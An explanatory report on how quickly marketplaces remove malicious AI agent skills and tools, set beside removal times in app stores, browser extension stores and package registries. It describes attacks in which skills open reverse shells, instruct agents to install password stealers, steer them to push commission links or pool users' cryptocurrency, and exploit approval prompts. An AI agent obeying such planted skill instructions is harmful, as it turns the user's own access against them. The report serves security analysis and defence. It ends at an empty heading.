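# Platform incentives and delays in removing malicious AI agent add-ons

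## Agent add-ons and the steps of a removal

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks for a user. It runs commands, edits files and sends requests to other services, then uses the results to choose its next action. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Most agents accept add-ons, which are extensions that strangers write and publish on marketplaces, where users and agents find them. A small share of these add-ons are designed to steal passwords or make the agent act against its user. To remove one, somebody has to find it and report it to the marketplace's operator. The operator then has to decide on the report and take down the listing, and somebody has to deal with the copies people already have. These steps take time, and people can keep installing the add-on until its listing is gone.

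### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

A skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts or reference files. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the agent receives the name and description of every skill on the machine. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads the full instructions. If those call for a script, the agent runs it and only the output enters the model's context, so the agent may never read the script's code.

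An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. Each tool has a name and typed parameters (a calendar server might offer "create event", with fields for a date and a title), so the model fills in specific fields instead of following free-form instructions. Some servers run on the publisher's machines, while others run on the user's computer with the user's access. Li and colleagues note that people typically install the second kind directly from a source repository, without any review.

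The word "plugin" has changed meaning. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024 were remote services that put no code on the user's machine. A Claude Code plugin is a package that can combine several kinds of extension, so it can do whatever its most dangerous part can do. SkillsMP's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the kinds as skills, commands that the user types, extra agents, and hooks, which run on an event such as saving a change to the code.

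### What an installation hands over

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a skill called math-calculator. The skill is described as a calculator, but line 32 of its script opens a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the user's computer remotely.

The attacker needed no flaw in the agent or the operating system for this. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that installing a skill just copies a folder to the place where the agent looks for skills, and creates no new privilege. The skill's author can then direct the agent, which already has access to the user's files, network connection and saved credentials. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its legitimate power has tricked it into using that power.

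Skills differ in how much they can do. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from two marketplaces and found evidence that half of the skills could run shell commands. About 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could access credentials. The sample excludes the most popular skills and those nobody installs, so these shares don't represent whole marketplaces. Only about one listing in twenty was judged likely malicious. Honest skills use the same capabilities as malicious ones, so a list of capabilities can't distinguish between them.

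The approval step doesn't protect the user much either. An author may list tools in the skill's header, but in at least one major agent the list turns off the confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available. Of 6,061 listings with a readable header, 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those understated what the folder could do. Li and colleagues add that a single approval covers every later session and every action. The approval is also tied to the skill's identity rather than to a version of its contents, so it still applies after someone rewrites the instructions.

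A skill used through Anthropic's programming interface runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine. In Claude Code, the same skill runs with the user's full local privileges unless the user turns isolation on.

### Who can delist what

ClawHub, the marketplace of the open-source agent OpenClaw, is a hosting marketplace, which means it stores the files of the skills it lists. Its moderators can hide or delete a skill, and according to OpenClaw's *clawhub moderation*, banning a publisher hides everything that publisher owns. In early 2026, OpenClaw's *docs* also described an automatic rule that hid a skill once more than three users had reported it. Because one operator controls both the listing and the download, one decision can stop installs from the site. OpenClaw accepts notices about malicious listings but sends reports of ordinary security bugs to the publisher,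 because ClawHub does not maintain or patch other people's code.

An indexing marketplace only lists files hosted elsewhere, usually on GitHub. Two examples are skills.rest and SkillsMP, an independent community project. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 73,193 skills from SkillsMP and 25,187 from skills.rest, and found that neither marketplace vetted what it listed. In mid-2026, SkillsMP still told users that it did not scan for malware.

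The largest index is skills.sh, which the cloud company Vercel runs. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* gave a total of 1,522,971 skills in late September 2026. Partner security firms audit the listings, and Vercel's *About skills.sh* commits the company to excluding a skill outright only if it fails every partner's audit. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, skills that the audits flag as malicious disappear from search and the popularity ranking, but their pages stay up with a warning.

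Even full exclusion from skills.sh would have a limited effect, because the install command takes the name of a GitHub repository and works for repositories that skills.sh has never listed. Vercel adds skills to the index after someone installs them with its tool. It can hide a skill and warn about it, but only the publisher or GitHub can remove the files. Someone who wants a malicious skill gone therefore has to persuade two operators. Vercel's *Contact* page directs notices about malicious skills to the company's security disclosure process, which does not oblige GitHub to act. The index can also lag behind changes to the files. In a post on Vercel's forum, *Why is a deleted skill still listed on skills.sh*, a user complained that a harmless skill kept its page after the publisher had renamed it.

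In a curated vendor directory, the company that makes the agent decides which add-ons to list. The strictest example was OpenAI's directory of ChatGPT plugins. OpenAI reviewed every plugin with automated and human checks before listing it. Because ChatGPT called plugins on remote servers, OpenAI could also disable them for all users at once, as it did when it ended the plugin program in April 2024. Directories of locally installed skills have no way to do this by default.

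A vendor's name on a marketplace doesn't guarantee that its add-ons are checked for malicious code. Anthropic opened its marketplace of Claude add-ons to companies on its Team plan in February 2026. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic began scanning the add-ons for malicious code in August, but only for customers on the Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats.

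On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave the skill standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the non-profit Linux Foundation that already looked after MCP. The transfer included the name and logo, the GitHub organisation and the agentskills.io domain, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals. Jones, in *Agent Skills*, describes a steering committee with members from several companies.

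The gift did not include a marketplace, so the foundation governs the format but gained no power to delist a skill from ClawHub or skills.sh. It could still affect removals indirectly. The proposed roadmap includes versioned releases of the standard and security guidance, and a future version could, for instance, tie a user's approval to the exact contents of a skill.

### The removal clock

The example below gives the time of each step in removing a hypothetical skill from a hosting marketplace.

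| Moment | Hour | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious version goes live | 0 | The publisher uploads it, or alters a skill that was harmless before |
| First detection | 180 | A researcher, a scanner or a user recognises it as malicious |
| First notice | 190 | A report reaches the operator |
| Decision | 198 | The operator concludes that the report is right |
| Delisting | 200 | Nobody can find or install the skill there any more |
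| Revocation | 500, or never | Someone disables the copies already on users' machines |

Exposure time runs from when the malicious version goes live until it can no longer be installed, which is 200 hours here. Response time runs from the first notice to the same endpoint, which is 10 hours. The operator could therefore truthfully advertise a same-day response even though the malicious version was available for more than eight days.

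Not all removals follow the same steps. If the operator's own scanner finds the skill, there may be no notice, and therefore no response time to report. A quarantine, which is a reversible block on installs during review, stops exposure before the decision. On an indexing marketplace, delisting may not end exposure, because the files remain on the code host.

Liu and colleagues reported 157 malicious skills, and the marketplaces removed all of them. This 100% removal rate is good evidence that the operators would act on a well-documented notice, but it does not show how long the skills had been available beforehand.

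### From hours to harm

A simple formula connects the clock to the damage:

$$H = r \times T \times L$$

Here $r$ is installs per hour, $T$ is exposure time in hours, and $L$ is the average loss per install. Suppose the invented skill gets 10 installs an hour and each costs its victim $50. The harm over 200 hours is 10 × 200 × $50 = $100,000.

If the operator cuts its response time from 10 hours to 5, exposure falls to 195 hours and harm to $97,500, a saving of 2.5%. Halving the time to first detection instead, from 180 hours to 90, reduces exposure to 110 hours and harm to $55,000. Halving the reporter's 10-hour delay between detection and notice would save the same 2.5% as the faster operator response.

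The result depends on a steady install rate, which is a generous assumption. Marketplaces that rank by installs push popular skills higher, so installs can speed up as a skill ages. Suppose a skill gets 10 installs an hour for the 190 hours before the notice arrives, then 190 an hour for the 10 hours the platform takes to respond. Each period brings 1,900 installs, so halving the response time cuts the harm by a quarter. A fast response prevents the most harm when an add-on is spreading quickly at the time somebody reports it.

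The loss per install isn't really fixed either, since a copy that survives delisting can go on doing damage.

### Measuring how long malicious add-ons last

Studies usually summarize many removals with one average, and the choice of average can change the conclusion. For example, if ten malicious skills stayed up for 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 170 hours, the median (the middle of the ordered list) is 3 hours and the mean is 20. The median describes a typical case, while the mean reflects the total time the skills were available. One skill accounts for 170 of the 200 hours, so if installs arrive at similar rates, it also does most of the harm. The median would still be 3 hours if that skill had stayed up for a year.

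Some skills are still up when a study ends. If one has been up for 30 days by then, we know only that its lifetime exceeds 30 days, which statisticians call right-censoring. Leaving such skills out makes removal look faster than it is, because the skills that take longest to remove are the most likely to still be up. Treating the last day of the study as their removal date also makes removal look faster.

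The standard remedy is a survival curve, which plots the share of add-ons still available against time since they went live. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the usual way to estimate one in 1958:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

At each removal time $t_i$, $d_i$ is the number of skills removed and $n_i$ is the number still available and under observation just before. A censored skill counts in $n_i$ until observation of it ends, and is not counted as a removal.

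Say a study follows ten malicious skills, counting days from when each one went live. Operators remove four on day 1, so the survival curve falls to 0.6. Two more went live late in the study, so observation of them ends on day 3, while they are still listed. That leaves four, and operators remove two of those on day 5, so the curve falls to 0.6 × (1 − 2/4) = 0.3. The last two are still listed when observation ends on day 10. The curve first drops to half or below on day 5, so the median lifetime is five days. Counting only the six removed skills would give a median of one day.

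This curve never reaches zero, so the full mean is unknown. The last two skills might stay up for another week or another year. But the area under the curve up to day 10 is 4.9 days, which is an estimate of how long the average skill was available during its first ten days. That figure can go into the harm formula for the same period.

The method assumes that skills that drop out of view last about as long as those that stay visible. Marketplaces can break that assumption. A crawler that relies on search results would stop finding a flagged skill on skills.sh and might record a removal, even though the page and files were still there. A single snapshot, like the one Liu and colleagues took in January 2026, misses every skill that was published and removed before the crawl, so it over-represents long-lived skills. Survival curves also can't include malicious add-ons that nobody has detected,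 some of which may last the longest.

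## Removal times in app stores, extension stores and code hosts

Years before anyone published an agent skill, researchers were measuring how long app stores, browser extension stores and package registries took to remove malicious software. Their results range from about three hours to more than three years. Part of that range reflects real differences between stores and between attacks, and the rest comes from how each study measured removal time and which malicious software it could observe.

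### The Chrome Web Store

Browser extensions closely resemble agent add-ons in that strangers write them, users install them from a store, and many can read or change the pages the user visits. Google runs the main store, the Chrome Web Store. Its staff review extensions before publication and can remove them afterwards.

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) reports a mean of 380 days between last update and removal for the 10,426 extensions that Google removed for containing malware between July 2020 and May 2023. The data came from ChromeStats, an archive that has crawled the store daily since July 2020. The longest gap was for TeleApp, which was last updated in December 2013 and stayed in the store until June 2022.

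The date of the last update is easy to obtain, but the extension may have become malicious at another time. Hsu and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because earlier versions may also have contained the malware, which would make the true exposure time longer. Calling them a lower bound seems a little too confident, because Chrome's older rules let an extension download code from an outside server after installation, so it could turn malicious without any update. TeleApp may have been harmless for most of those eight and a half years.

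*Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) reports a much longer figure, a median of 581 days. The researchers crawled the store daily from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected 366,617 extensions. They also recorded Google's label for each extension that left the store: malware, policy violation, minor policy violation, or none if the developer withdrew it. They then used software to group extensions that behaved alike. It lists the settings each extension declares and the browser functions it calls, converts the list into a vector of 768 numbers, and groups extensions whose vectors are close together. If Google had taken down one member of a group, the researchers counted the whole group as infringing.

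Of the 100,957 infringing extensions identified, Google had taken down 72,699, developers had withdrawn 11,237, and 17,021 were still in the store. Time to removal was measured from the release of the infringing version. Extensions still listed were included in the survival curve as right-censored.

The 380-day and 581-day figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only malware and the second covers every kind of rule-breaking. In the largest groups, 83% of the rule-breakers were new-tab extensions, which show a wallpaper whenever the user opens a tab. For extensions that Google labelled as malware, Moreno and colleagues found a median of 282 days. The 380 days is a mean, so the two figures could describe much the same removals. The two studies also measured time in nearly the same way, since Moreno and colleagues used the most recent version of each extension.

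Including the extensions still in the store also raises the 581-day figure. This is appropriate if they break the rules, but some may not. One group contains 878 kiosk apps, which just open a website full-screen, and 717 of them were still listed. Moreno and colleagues could not determine whether these apps broke any rule. The 282-day median for malware is probably too short, because only extensions that have left the store are labelled, so malware still up in March 2024 can't have been counted.

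Google's labels aren't very consistent either. In one group of about 2,500 nearly identical wallpaper extensions, Google labelled 822 as malware, 829 as policy violations and 899 as minor policy violations. So neither study gives the typical lifetime of a specific kind of malware, such as a password-stealing extension. They do show roughly how long removal took: malware that Google eventually removed had usually been available for months. Of the extensions Google took down for any reason, it removed 13% within a month and 4% within a week.

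Some of the delay came after Google had already removed another extension containing the same code. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot extensions with an identical background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations, on 20 January, 11 February and 17 March 2023, though none of the three had changed between those dates. Moreno and colleagues estimate that 86% of infringing extensions were copies or near copies of extensions Google had already removed.

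A long stay in the store doesn't imply many victims. Half of the infringing extensions that had left the store had about a dozen users or fewer. One group of some 1,200 new-tab extensions lasted two months at most but reached a combined 154 million users, so in the harm formula its $T$ was modest and its $r$ was very large.

### Google Play and Apple's App Store

The most detailed measurement for Google Play is now several years old. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2021) used data from Norton's security app on 11.7 million Android devices between January 2019 and February 2020. The security app recorded each harmful app it found and, where possible, the store that had installed it. Shen and colleagues counted an app as harmful only if it had at least four detections on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus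 programs. They then measured the time between the first and last installation they saw of the same file from the same store. The mean for Google Play was 77.6 days, or 78.7 days for malware alone.

If Norton first records a file installed from Google Play on 1 March and last records it on 20 May, the file's exposure is measured at 80 days, even if it was available from January to July. The measure is therefore a lower bound on exposure time, and it restarts with every new version because each version is a new file. Shen and colleagues found 1,349 apps on Google Play whose successive versions belonged to different families of harmful software, and those apps lasted 250 days on average.

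The paper's abstract describes the 77 days as a delay between identifying an app and removing it. Norton's product had identified the apps by flagging them on customers' phones, but the data include no date on which anyone told Google, so the figure is better classed as an exposure time.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that harmful apps lasted longer on Google Play than on most other Android stores. The mean was about 30 days on the Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo stores and 53 days on Samsung's. The method may exaggerate this gap because it measures the time between sightings of an app, not how long the app was actually available, and that time tends to be longer when more phones are monitored. Norton detected 81,000 harmful files from Google Play and only 3,000 from Oppo's store.

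An earlier study checked the listings directly. *Beyond Google Play* (2018) describes two crawls of Google Play and a range of Chinese app stores, about eight months apart. Google had removed 84% of the potentially malicious apps found in the first crawl. The Chinese stores had removed between 0.01% and 34.5%. This is a fairer comparison between stores, because the same test applied to all of them, but two snapshots can't show when in those eight months an app disappeared. If Google removed apps at a constant rate, the 16% that remained would imply a half-life $h$, in months, of

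$$0.16 = 2^{-8/h}, \qquad h \approx 3.$$

The estimate is about three months, counted from the first crawl. It is rough because the rate was surely not constant and any single crawl over-represents apps that last a long time, but it is consistent with a lower bound of 78 days on the mean.

Shen and colleagues report that the Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo stores removed more than 90% of harmful files, and they suggest that Chinese stores had improved since 2017. The stores may have improved, but the study counted a file as removed once no phone in its sample installed it again, so an unpopular file could count as removed while its listing was still up.

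Removal from one store often left the app available in another. Of the apps that many antivirus programs flagged and Google removed between the two crawls, 11,623 were also in at least one Chinese store, and more than 70% of those were still in at least one in April 2018. Apps could also move from Chinese stores to Google Play. Shen and colleagues followed a repackaged app that appeared in Oppo's store for two weeks in August 2019, then briefly in Vivo's, and then on Google Play from September 2019 to January 2020. They saw it on five devices that got it from Oppo's or Vivo's store and on 215 that got it from Google Play.

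There is plenty of data on removals from Apple's App Store but very little on malware. *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (Lin, 2021) compared daily snapshots of the whole store from January 2019 to April 2020 and found that more than a million apps had disappeared, an average of 2,324 a day. The snapshots don't show whether Apple removed an app or its developer withdrew it. Most of the missing apps were probably abandoned, since 85% had no user ratings. Lifetimes calculated from this set would mainly describe how long Apple tolerates neglected apps. Still, some of the apps were clearly deceptive and widely used. Fawn weather pass, a gambling app presented as a weather forecast, had 119,759 ratings by the time it left the store.

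The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish regular figures on the notices they receive. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) covers January to June 2025. In that period, people in the EU sent the App Store 2,120 notices of illegal content. Apple acted on 496 of them, and the median time to take action was four days. In an earlier edition, Apple had acted on 338 of 2,140 notices, with the same median time.

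Apple's median response time of four days is a poor guide to how quickly it handles malware. The reporting form has no category for malware, and 1,517 of the 2,120 notices alleged a violation of intellectual property. Apple also calculates the median from completed decisions only, so a difficult notice that had been waiting since January would not have counted. Leaving out malicious skills that are still listed when a study ends is the same mistake.

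Apple does give some figures on removals that did not start with a notice. In the same six months, it removed 48,205 apps. It took millions of measures, mostly concerning user accounts and reviews, and 11,574 of them were for fraud. It attributed 37,406 measures to a cleanup of outdated apps. It did not report how long any of the apps had been available.

The 2026 edition comes closer to measuring exposure. According to PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*, Apple counted 259.8 million downloads of apps that it removed between January and June 2026. This number corresponds to $r \times T$ in the harm formula, summed over all the removed apps. A separate figure for fraudulent apps would be very useful, but PPC Land gives only the total.

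### Package registries and code hosts

Programmers download ready-made code, called packages, from registries, chiefly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone can upload a package, so an attacker can publish a malicious one. An attacker can also steal a maintainer's login or publishing token and release a malicious version of a package that people already use.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks of the second kind, ten on npm and two on PyPI. They run from eslint-scope in 2018 to axios, a widely used library for web requests, in March 2026. The attackers published 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The longest known time was two and a half days. Only five releases may have lasted more than a day, four of eslint-config-prettier and one of @rspack/core, and the removal time of one of those five is unknown.

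Many of the removal times are approximate, because the registries no longer serve the malicious files and Santos-Grueiro had to rely on advisories and accounts written after the attacks. Seventeen times are exact, 20 are upper bounds, three are inferences and one is unknown, so the true median could be shorter than 3.1 hours. The choice of incidents probably affects the result more. An attack was included only if somebody had published a list of the malicious versions and traced them to stolen credentials, and people are more likely to do this for a famous package.

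Santos-Grueiro also compiled a much larger census from the GitHub Advisory Database, covering npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. It includes packages that had at least three apparently clean versions before the attack. There were 1,654 such packages, with 4,229 malicious versions. Removal times weren't available for all of these, so the study used the time from publication to a public advisory instead:

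| Time from publication | Share of malicious versions with an advisory |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 76% |
| 7 days | 83% |
| 30 days | 90% |
| 365 days | more than 99% |

Advisories often appear after npm has already removed the version, so actual exposure times were shorter than these. Even so, roughly 420 versions went more than 30 days without an advisory, far longer than 3.1 hours. The evidence is also weaker than the number of versions suggests, because the 1,654 packages came from only 33 incidents. A single worm or campaign can hit hundreds of packages within a few days, so how quickly defenders spot one campaign can change all of these percentages.

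The census leaves out packages that were malicious from the start, which can stay up far longer. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole login credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It was added to the registry in March 2021, and nobody identified it until November 2024. In those three years and eight months it accumulated 37,100 downloads, or about 28 a day.

For comparison, the npm package semver, which was not among the 12 hijacked projects, gets about a billion downloads a week, or 37,100 every 22 seconds. Many of those downloads are of older versions, so a malicious release would account for only some of them. But a malicious release of a package this popular could still reach more machines in its first few minutes than the credential stealer did in total.

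None of these studies timed the removal of malicious repositories from GitHub, where indexing marketplaces usually find their files. They also don't cover the stores for code-editor extensions, such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code Marketplace and the open-source alternative Open VSX. The npm figures are a doubtful substitute for GitHub figures, even though GitHub owns npm, because deleting one version of a package is a smaller step than deleting a repository.

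### The figures side by side

| Store and source | Period | What starts and stops the clock | Exposure time | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play, harmful apps (Shen and colleagues) | 2019–2020 | First to last observed install of a file | Mean 78 days, a lower bound | Not measured |
| Chrome Web Store, malware (Hsu and colleagues) | Removals 2020–2023 | Last update to removal | Mean 380 days | Not measured |
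| Chrome Web Store, malware (Moreno and colleagues) | 2020–2024 | Release of infringing version to removal | Median 282 days | Not measured |
| Chrome Web Store, all infringing extensions (Moreno and colleagues) | 2020–2024 | The same, with lookalikes still listed as censored | Median 581 days | Not measured |
| npm and PyPI, 12 hijackings (Santos-Grueiro) | 2018–2026 | Publication to removal | Median 3.1 hours | Not measured |
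| npm, census of attacked packages (Santos-Grueiro) | 2023–2026 | Publication to advisory, as a stand-in for removal | 76% within a day, 90% within 30 days | Not measured |
| PyPI, one credential stealer (Toda and Mori) | 2021–2024 | Publication to discovery | About 3 years and 8 months | Not measured |
| App Store in the EU, all notices (Apple) | January–June 2025 | Notice to action | Not reported | Median 4 days |

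The response column is nearly empty because response time is counted from the first notice, and usually only the operator knows that date unless the researchers sent the notice themselves. Moreno and colleagues reported 180 infringing extensions to Google, including 23 that had no content and came from Google's own corporate accounts. Google removed those 23 shortly afterwards, although the group they belonged to dated back to 2015. Empty extensions harm nobody, so this isn't evidence about malware, but it illustrates how a short response time can follow years of exposure.

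### Which comparisons hold up

Comparisons within a single study are the safest, because the sample and the way time is measured stay the same. Moreno and colleagues found a median of 282 days for malware and 743 for policy violations, so Google probably removes extensions faster when it considers them malicious, even allowing for the erratic labels. The two Chrome studies used different archives but measured lifetimes in similar ways, and both found that malware lasted many months.

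Removal times depend on the type of attack, so the table doesn't show that npm removes malware two thousand times faster than Google does. A hijacked package has maintainers who may notice a release they didn't make and enough users that some will look into odd behaviour within hours, while a new extension with a dozen users has neither. The best evidence comes from PyPI, which removed some malware within hours but hosted the credential stealer for 44 months. A new skill from an unknown publisher has more in common with the credential stealer than with axios.

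Studies also disagree about what counts as malicious. Moreno and colleagues looked up 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them and had another 3% on file with no detections. Shen and colleagues' test for malware, which requires at least four VirusTotal detections, would therefore have missed nearly all of these extensions. Studies that rely on antivirus programs may be measuring almost entirely different software from those that rely on an operator's decisions.

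Every row of the table leaves out malware that nobody has found, and this distorts recent figures more than old ones. Suppose ten malicious packages go live in January, and people find four within a day, three after 18 months and three after four years. A researcher who looks at the end of the first year knows about only the first four and reports a median removal time of less than one day, when the true median is 18 months. Statisticians call this right truncation, and a survival curve doesn't correct for it. It also makes the last row of the npm census look better than it should, since a version published in 2026 can't yet have waited a year for its advisory. A study of PyPI at the end of 2023 would have missed the credential stealer, which by then had been available for more than two and a half years.

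A cleanup can distort the figures in the other direction. In early October 2020, Google removed almost all of a group of 863 extensions, mainly wallpaper extensions for new tabs. Apple also removed apps in waves. Lin found peaks roughly every four weeks, with 33,173 apps disappearing on one day in January 2019. If a store removes 100 new malicious extensions after ten days each, and in the same year removes 100 old ones that had been up for three years, its average lifetime at removal is more than 550 days. Had it left the old ones up, the average would have been 10 days, but its users would have been less safe.

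## Removal times in agent skill and tool marketplaces

The skill format dates only from October 2025, so no malicious skill can have been available for three years yet. There are also too few documented cases to estimate a survival curve. Security firms and journalists have published at least one date for several removals in 2026, but not a complete set for any of them.

### ClawHavoc

The best-dated case is ClawHavoc, a campaign against ClawHub. *ClawHavoc*, a reconstruction by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. That skill posed as a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket, and a few more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts began a mass release of 386 skills, 354 of them from an account called hightower6eu. The security firm Koi exposed the campaign on 1 February. On 3 February, OpenClaw's community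 announced on GitHub that it had removed the skills by hand.

Many of these skills contained no malware themselves. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* describes, for example, a skill for summarising YouTube videos whose "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program to install first. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive on GitHub, which antivirus scanners can't open. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal, and it downloaded a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

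The main wave was therefore available for at most four days, from the start of 31 January to the end of 3 February. The response time was also at most four days, because the skills could only be reported after they were published. The date of the first notice isn't public, and Koi doesn't say when it gave ClawHub its full list of malicious skills. According to Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days*, ClawHub's maintainer had received a notice and admitted that the registry couldn't be secured, but most of the skills were still online. This description fits the days just before the cleanup.

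The cleanup was incomplete. On 5 February Antiy could still reach 60 packages, with 14,285 downloads in total, from an account called moonshine-100rze. Trend Micro found hundreds of the campaign's malicious skills across ClawHub and SkillsMP, so cleaning up one marketplace could leave copies in the other. ClawHub's moderators also couldn't shut down the server that delivered the Mac malware, which was still supplying malware for new malicious skills more than three months after the first public warnings.

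### Why the counts range from 341 to 1,184

The largest published total for the early attacks on ClawHub is more than three times the smallest, and it isn't the most recent. Two further counts help explain the gap. VirusTotal (2026) counted only the skills it had analysed from hightower6eu. In *malicious clawhub skills target openclaw users*, OpenSourceMalware counted uploads in two batches.

| Count | Source | Date | What it includes |
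|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi | 1 February | Malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub, 335 of them from ClawHavoc |
| 314 | VirusTotal | 2 February | Skills from hightower6eu analysed so far, all malicious |
| 414 | OpenSourceMalware | 27 January to 2 February | 28 skills in the first batch and 386 in the second |
| 1,184 | Antiy | 5 February | Malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository, from 12 accounts |
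| 824 | Koi | 16 February | Malicious skills found as ClawHub grew past 10,700 listings |

Koi's count of 341 and OpenSourceMalware's count of 414 probably differ mainly because attackers kept uploading after Koi's audit. The "about 400" in news reports is either the sum of the two batches or the second batch alone.

Antiy's figure is so much larger at least partly because it includes skills that ClawHub had already deleted. Antiy also attributes 677 packages to the account hightower6eu but only 354 of the skills in the mass release, perhaps because the account uploaded the same skills repeatedly or because Antiy counted each version as a package. The total of 1,184 covers everything malicious that Antiy found in ClawHub's history up to 5 February, and far fewer malicious skills may have been available on any one day. Koi's 824 comes from repeated scans of the marketplace, which would miss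 a skill that appeared and disappeared between scans.

Three accounts uploaded 1,127 of the 1,184 packages Antiy counted. Since a ban covers all of a publisher's skills, moderators could have removed 95% of the packages with three bans.

### The fake clawhub skill and its successor

*Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, by the security company Snyk, describes one of the skills, which an account called zaycv published as clawhub and disguised as ClawHub's own command-line tool. Snyk researcher Luca Beurer-Kellner found it on 2 February, when it had 7,743 downloads. It was gone on 3 February, but later that day a colleague found a renamed version, clawdhub1, which was still available when Snyk published its warning on 4 February.

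The response time appears to be about a day, but both the start and end times are uncertain. Snyk doesn't record when it told ClawHub. Koi's list also included a skill named clawhub, so the moderators may have acted on Koi's notice. Snyk also calls 2 February a Sunday, but it was a Monday, so the discovery may have been a day earlier.

The fake tool's upload date is unknown. If Antiy is right that the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, the tool collected its downloads in about a week, or at least 1,000 a day. Download counters are easy to inflate and one person can download a skill many times, so there were probably fewer victims than downloads. Even so, leaving the tool up for one more day could have exposed hundreds of people.

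The renamed skill, clawdhub1, had nearly 100 installations by 4 February. Removing the original probably reduced the harm even though the attacker came back, because a renamed skill starts with no downloads and no place in the popularity ranking. Snyk names zaycv as the publisher of both skills, so ClawHub seems to have deleted the original without banning the account in time to stop the second. The date clawdhub1 was removed is not public.

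### Malicious skills on ClawHub after the cleanup

After the February attacks, ClawHub brought in outside companies to scan its skills. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub wasn't blocking.

One of them was omnicogg, which delivered the same Mac malware from the same server as ClawHavoc. JFrog, another security company, had disclosed it publicly in March, but anyone could still download it in mid-May, more than six weeks later.

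Unit 42 doesn't report whether JFrog also notified ClawHub, so it's unclear whether those six weeks count as response time. If JFrog sent a notice, ClawHub left it unresolved for more than six weeks and needs to make decisions faster. Otherwise, the skill stayed up because nobody passed on a public warning, a problem that calls for better reporting.

Two other skills, both fake assistants for TradingView, a site for following financial markets, have a firm start date because a single account published them on 17 May. Their instructions sent the agent to a web page with a command that installed a password stealer, much as in the February attacks. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them, but Unit 42 doesn't give the date of its report or of the deletions. On 25 June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described malicious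 skills that included two Mac password stealers. If those two were the TradingView skills and ClawHub had already deleted them, they were available for less than six weeks.

For the remaining two skills, it's harder to say when to start measuring removal time. One, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser. Every time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list without uploading a new version, so ClawHub's records wouldn't show when the recommendations changed. The other, letssendit, had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token before anyone else and profit when the price rose.

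### Who removed the skills that Liu and colleagues reported

SkillsMP and skills.rest only index skills, so "removed" can mean that a page disappeared from the index or that the files disappeared from GitHub. The largest set of removals comes from Liu and colleagues, who began with 98,380 skills from 13,590 GitHub repositories. With help from a language model, they searched the scripts and instructions for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in a sealed environment that contained fake passwords and keys as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers examined those 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

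The first version of the paper reports that 147 of the 157 (93.6%) were gone within 30 days of disclosure and that the other ten were still under review. The later version counts all 157 as removed or deindexed. The last ten could have gone after the first version appeared, so the two figures are compatible, but they don't show that all 157 were gone within 30 days.

Liu and colleagues credit the marketplaces' maintainers with the removals and don't mention GitHub deleting any files. The term "deindexed" also refers to removal from an index. The marketplaces therefore probably dropped the listings while some of the files stayed on GitHub. Outsiders can't check because the researchers withheld the repositories' addresses to prevent misuse. The marketplaces took at most 30 days to act on 147 skills, but exposure may have continued on GitHub.

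The upload dates are missing too. Skills had existed for only about three months when the researchers took their snapshot in January 2026, so none of the 157 had been available for longer than that.

The number of removals also overstates how many separate decisions maintainers made. A single actor had made 85 of the 157 skills from one template, each with the same 26 lines of text. A maintainer who accepted that one of them was malicious would presumably have removed the rest. Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent confirmation of their verdicts. That seems generous, because these marketplaces didn't vet what they listed, and a maintainer could have deleted everything on the researchers' list without examining it.

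### Two campaigns on skills.sh

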